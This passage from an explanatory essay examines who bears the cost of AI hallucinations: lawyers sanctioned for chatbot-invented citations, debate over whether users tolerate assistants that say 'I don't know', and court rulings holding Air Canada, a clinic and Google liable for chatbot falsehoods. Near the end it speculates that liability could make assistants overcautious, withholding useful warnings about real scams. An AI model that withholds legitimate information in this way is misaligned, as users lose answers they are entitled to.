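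In both experiments, people judged one answer after another and had no other task. Someone who sees the same phrase forty times a day may stop reading it.

### Invented citations in court

Courts provide the best public record of people who were penalized for relying on an assistant's mistakes. In 2023, a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. The case, *Mata v. Avianca*, was the first of these disputes to become widely known. Most press figures since then come from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris. The database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

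Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It omits filings with fake citations that nobody noticed or that the judge ignored.

Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) called the growth in 2025 an "explosion". This year the number of cases has started to fall. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits the decline mostly to better models and tools, and he doesn't consider hallucinated citations a major problem given how few cases there are.

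Some of the fall is probably real, but the latest figures will rise. The database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October, so it grew by 150 in about six weeks. Only 117 of its cases are from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older decisions that Charlotin found late. The decline may reflect better models, but lawyers may also have learned to check the output. A model that stops inventing cases can still misdescribe real ones, as in the HalluHard results, and opponents and judges are less likely to notice those errors.

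Most of the people caught were representing themselves, often because they couldn't get a lawyer, according to Nadia Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries in October and found 885 for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

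Penalties for lawyers are usually modest. Vaquill AI found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 entries, with a median of $3,000. These figures include other parties' legal fees as well as fines. The largest was $110,204 in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case in which fake citations were removed from a filing but the statements of law they supposedly supported stayed in. The court called this a coverup.

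Courts seem to punish evasion more than the original mistake. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. Another appeals court, in *Lnu v. Blanche*, fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. A Canadian lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs, the highest figure from any court or tribunal in Canada, according to an expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that a Florida lawyer whose filings contained at least 46 hallucinations was fined and referred to the state bar.

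An assistant's errors can also harm people who never used it, such as a client who loses a case because of a lawyer's false citations. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York judge who imposed sanctions that ended the case, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in the appeal of a murder conviction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

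In all of these cases, the person who filed the document or somebody close to them bore the cost, and the model's developer paid nothing.

### Would users leave an assistant that often abstains?

Developers who don't bear the consequences of their models' errors have less reason to risk annoying customers with abstentions. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, responding to OpenAI's paper on hallucination in The Conversation in September 2025, argued that users accustomed to confident answers would quickly abandon ChatGPT if it said "I don't know" to even 30% of queries. As evidence, he cited an air-quality project in which people engaged less with the display when it flagged uncertain readings.

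That is weak evidence for a claim about chatbots. Human ratings also support it, since raters mark down hedged answers, but a rater comparing two replies is making a different decision from a customer considering whether to cancel a subscription.

The 30% is also hard to believe for ordinary use. Claude Opus 4.5 did withhold about a third of its answers on SimpleQA, but those questions are unusually hard. If 5% of a user's questions are that hard, and the assistant withholds answers to only a third of those, it will abstain on fewer than 2% of all questions, and few people would leave over that. The argument is much stronger against assistants that can't separate their right answers from their wrong ones, such as the fine-tuned models that had to withhold one or two right answers for every wrong one they prevented.

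Confident errors can drive users away as well. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Dhuliawala and colleagues had people play a betting game with an AI's help. A few answers with misleading confidence damaged players' trust, which recovered very slowly. But users lose trust this way only if they discover the error, and the game ensured that they did. Someone who never learns that an assistant gave them the wrong birthday has no reason to switch to another one, so a company can lose more customers over an "I don't know" than over a wrong answer nobody checks.

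Professional users might pay for restraint because they have more to lose. Xing accepted this for uses where a mistake is expensive, such as running critical infrastructure. Lawyers are a good test, and the results so far are mixed. Hicks cites one industry report that found most legal professionals use general-purpose AI tools at work, and a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI, up from 80% a year earlier. So the threat of sanctions hasn't stopped lawyers from using ordinary chatbots.

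Many lawyers pay for specialist research tools, which suggests they value reliability. But UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. Buyers couldn't easily check the accuracy they were promised. Vaquill AI counted roughly 30 to 40 American cases involving lawyers in which the record names a product sold to the profession.

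The size of the fines may explain some of this. If an unchecked brief has a 1-in-500 chance of a $3,000 penalty, the average cost is $6 per brief, less than a few minutes of most lawyers' time. Suspensions and lost cases cost far more, but they are rare, and people tend not to pay for protection against something they think only happens to careless colleagues. I know of no published sales data that shows whether professionals choose an assistant *because* it abstains.

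### When a company answers for its chatbot

A company has more reason to prevent its chatbot's errors if courts make it pay for them. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

A German appeal court in Hamm reached a similar result on 12 May 2026. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) describes how a cosmetic surgery clinic's chatbot had called two of its doctors specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title they did not hold. The court ordered the clinic to stop. It rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) notes that the decision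 was not final in June and that the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

In both cases the business that put the chatbot on its website was liable, regardless of who had built the underlying model. A company that also builds the model has no separate developer to blame. A Hamburg court held the operator of Grok, the chatbot on X, liable for the chatbot's false claim that a German association received government money, according to OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026).

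The most detailed ruling so far concerns Google. Two related publishing companies sued over the AI overviews that appear above its search results. When someone searched for one company's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the overview began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and bills for phone calls that never happened. It had mixed the publishers up with other companies. On 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop making most of these claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The order was an interim injunction and awarded no damages.

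Google argued that it was only displaying information from other websites, for which German law gives search engines considerable protection. The court disagreed because the overview summarised and evaluated the results in its own words. Above all, it contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, so the publishers had nobody else to sue.

Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges answered that someone is still responsible for a statement even if a reader could disprove it with further research. They also said the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every link. That seems right to me as a description of the product, and it fits the evidence that general warnings do little. The links may not help much either. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*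 (2026) cites an analysis by the start-up Oumi, which found that 91% of the overviews were correct but that the linked sources didn't support 56% of the correct ones.

The ruling may not last. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported in June that Google said it would appeal. Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court refused to treat AI summaries as the search company's own commercial statements, reasoning that users understand them as summaries of other people's websites. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) supports the Berlin approach. The courts clearly disagreed about what an ordinary user thinks an overview is, though their decisions don't directly contradict each other, since the Berlin claims were about trademarks and unfair competition.

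It is also unclear how much a hedge would protect a company. The Munich court noted that the overview gave no sign that its content might be unreliable. In the American case *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. ChatGPT's warnings about errors counted in the company's favour, and the journalist had not believed the claim. If courts accept a standard disclaimer, developers can reduce their liability without making answers more accurate.

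Liability could also make assistants too cautious. Nobody in these cases sued over a withheld answer. A company that pays for false accusations but not for omissions might stop its assistant from discussing complaints about any business, including real scams users need to hear about. Grünecker raises a similar worry about overly restrictive moderation. The Munich court suggested that Google could take the narrower step of comparing an overview with its source pages, at least after someone had complained. The publishers complained on 2 February and said that a similar overview was still appearing on 10 February. Checking the linked pages would have caught the error, because none of them connected the publishers with the companies in question.
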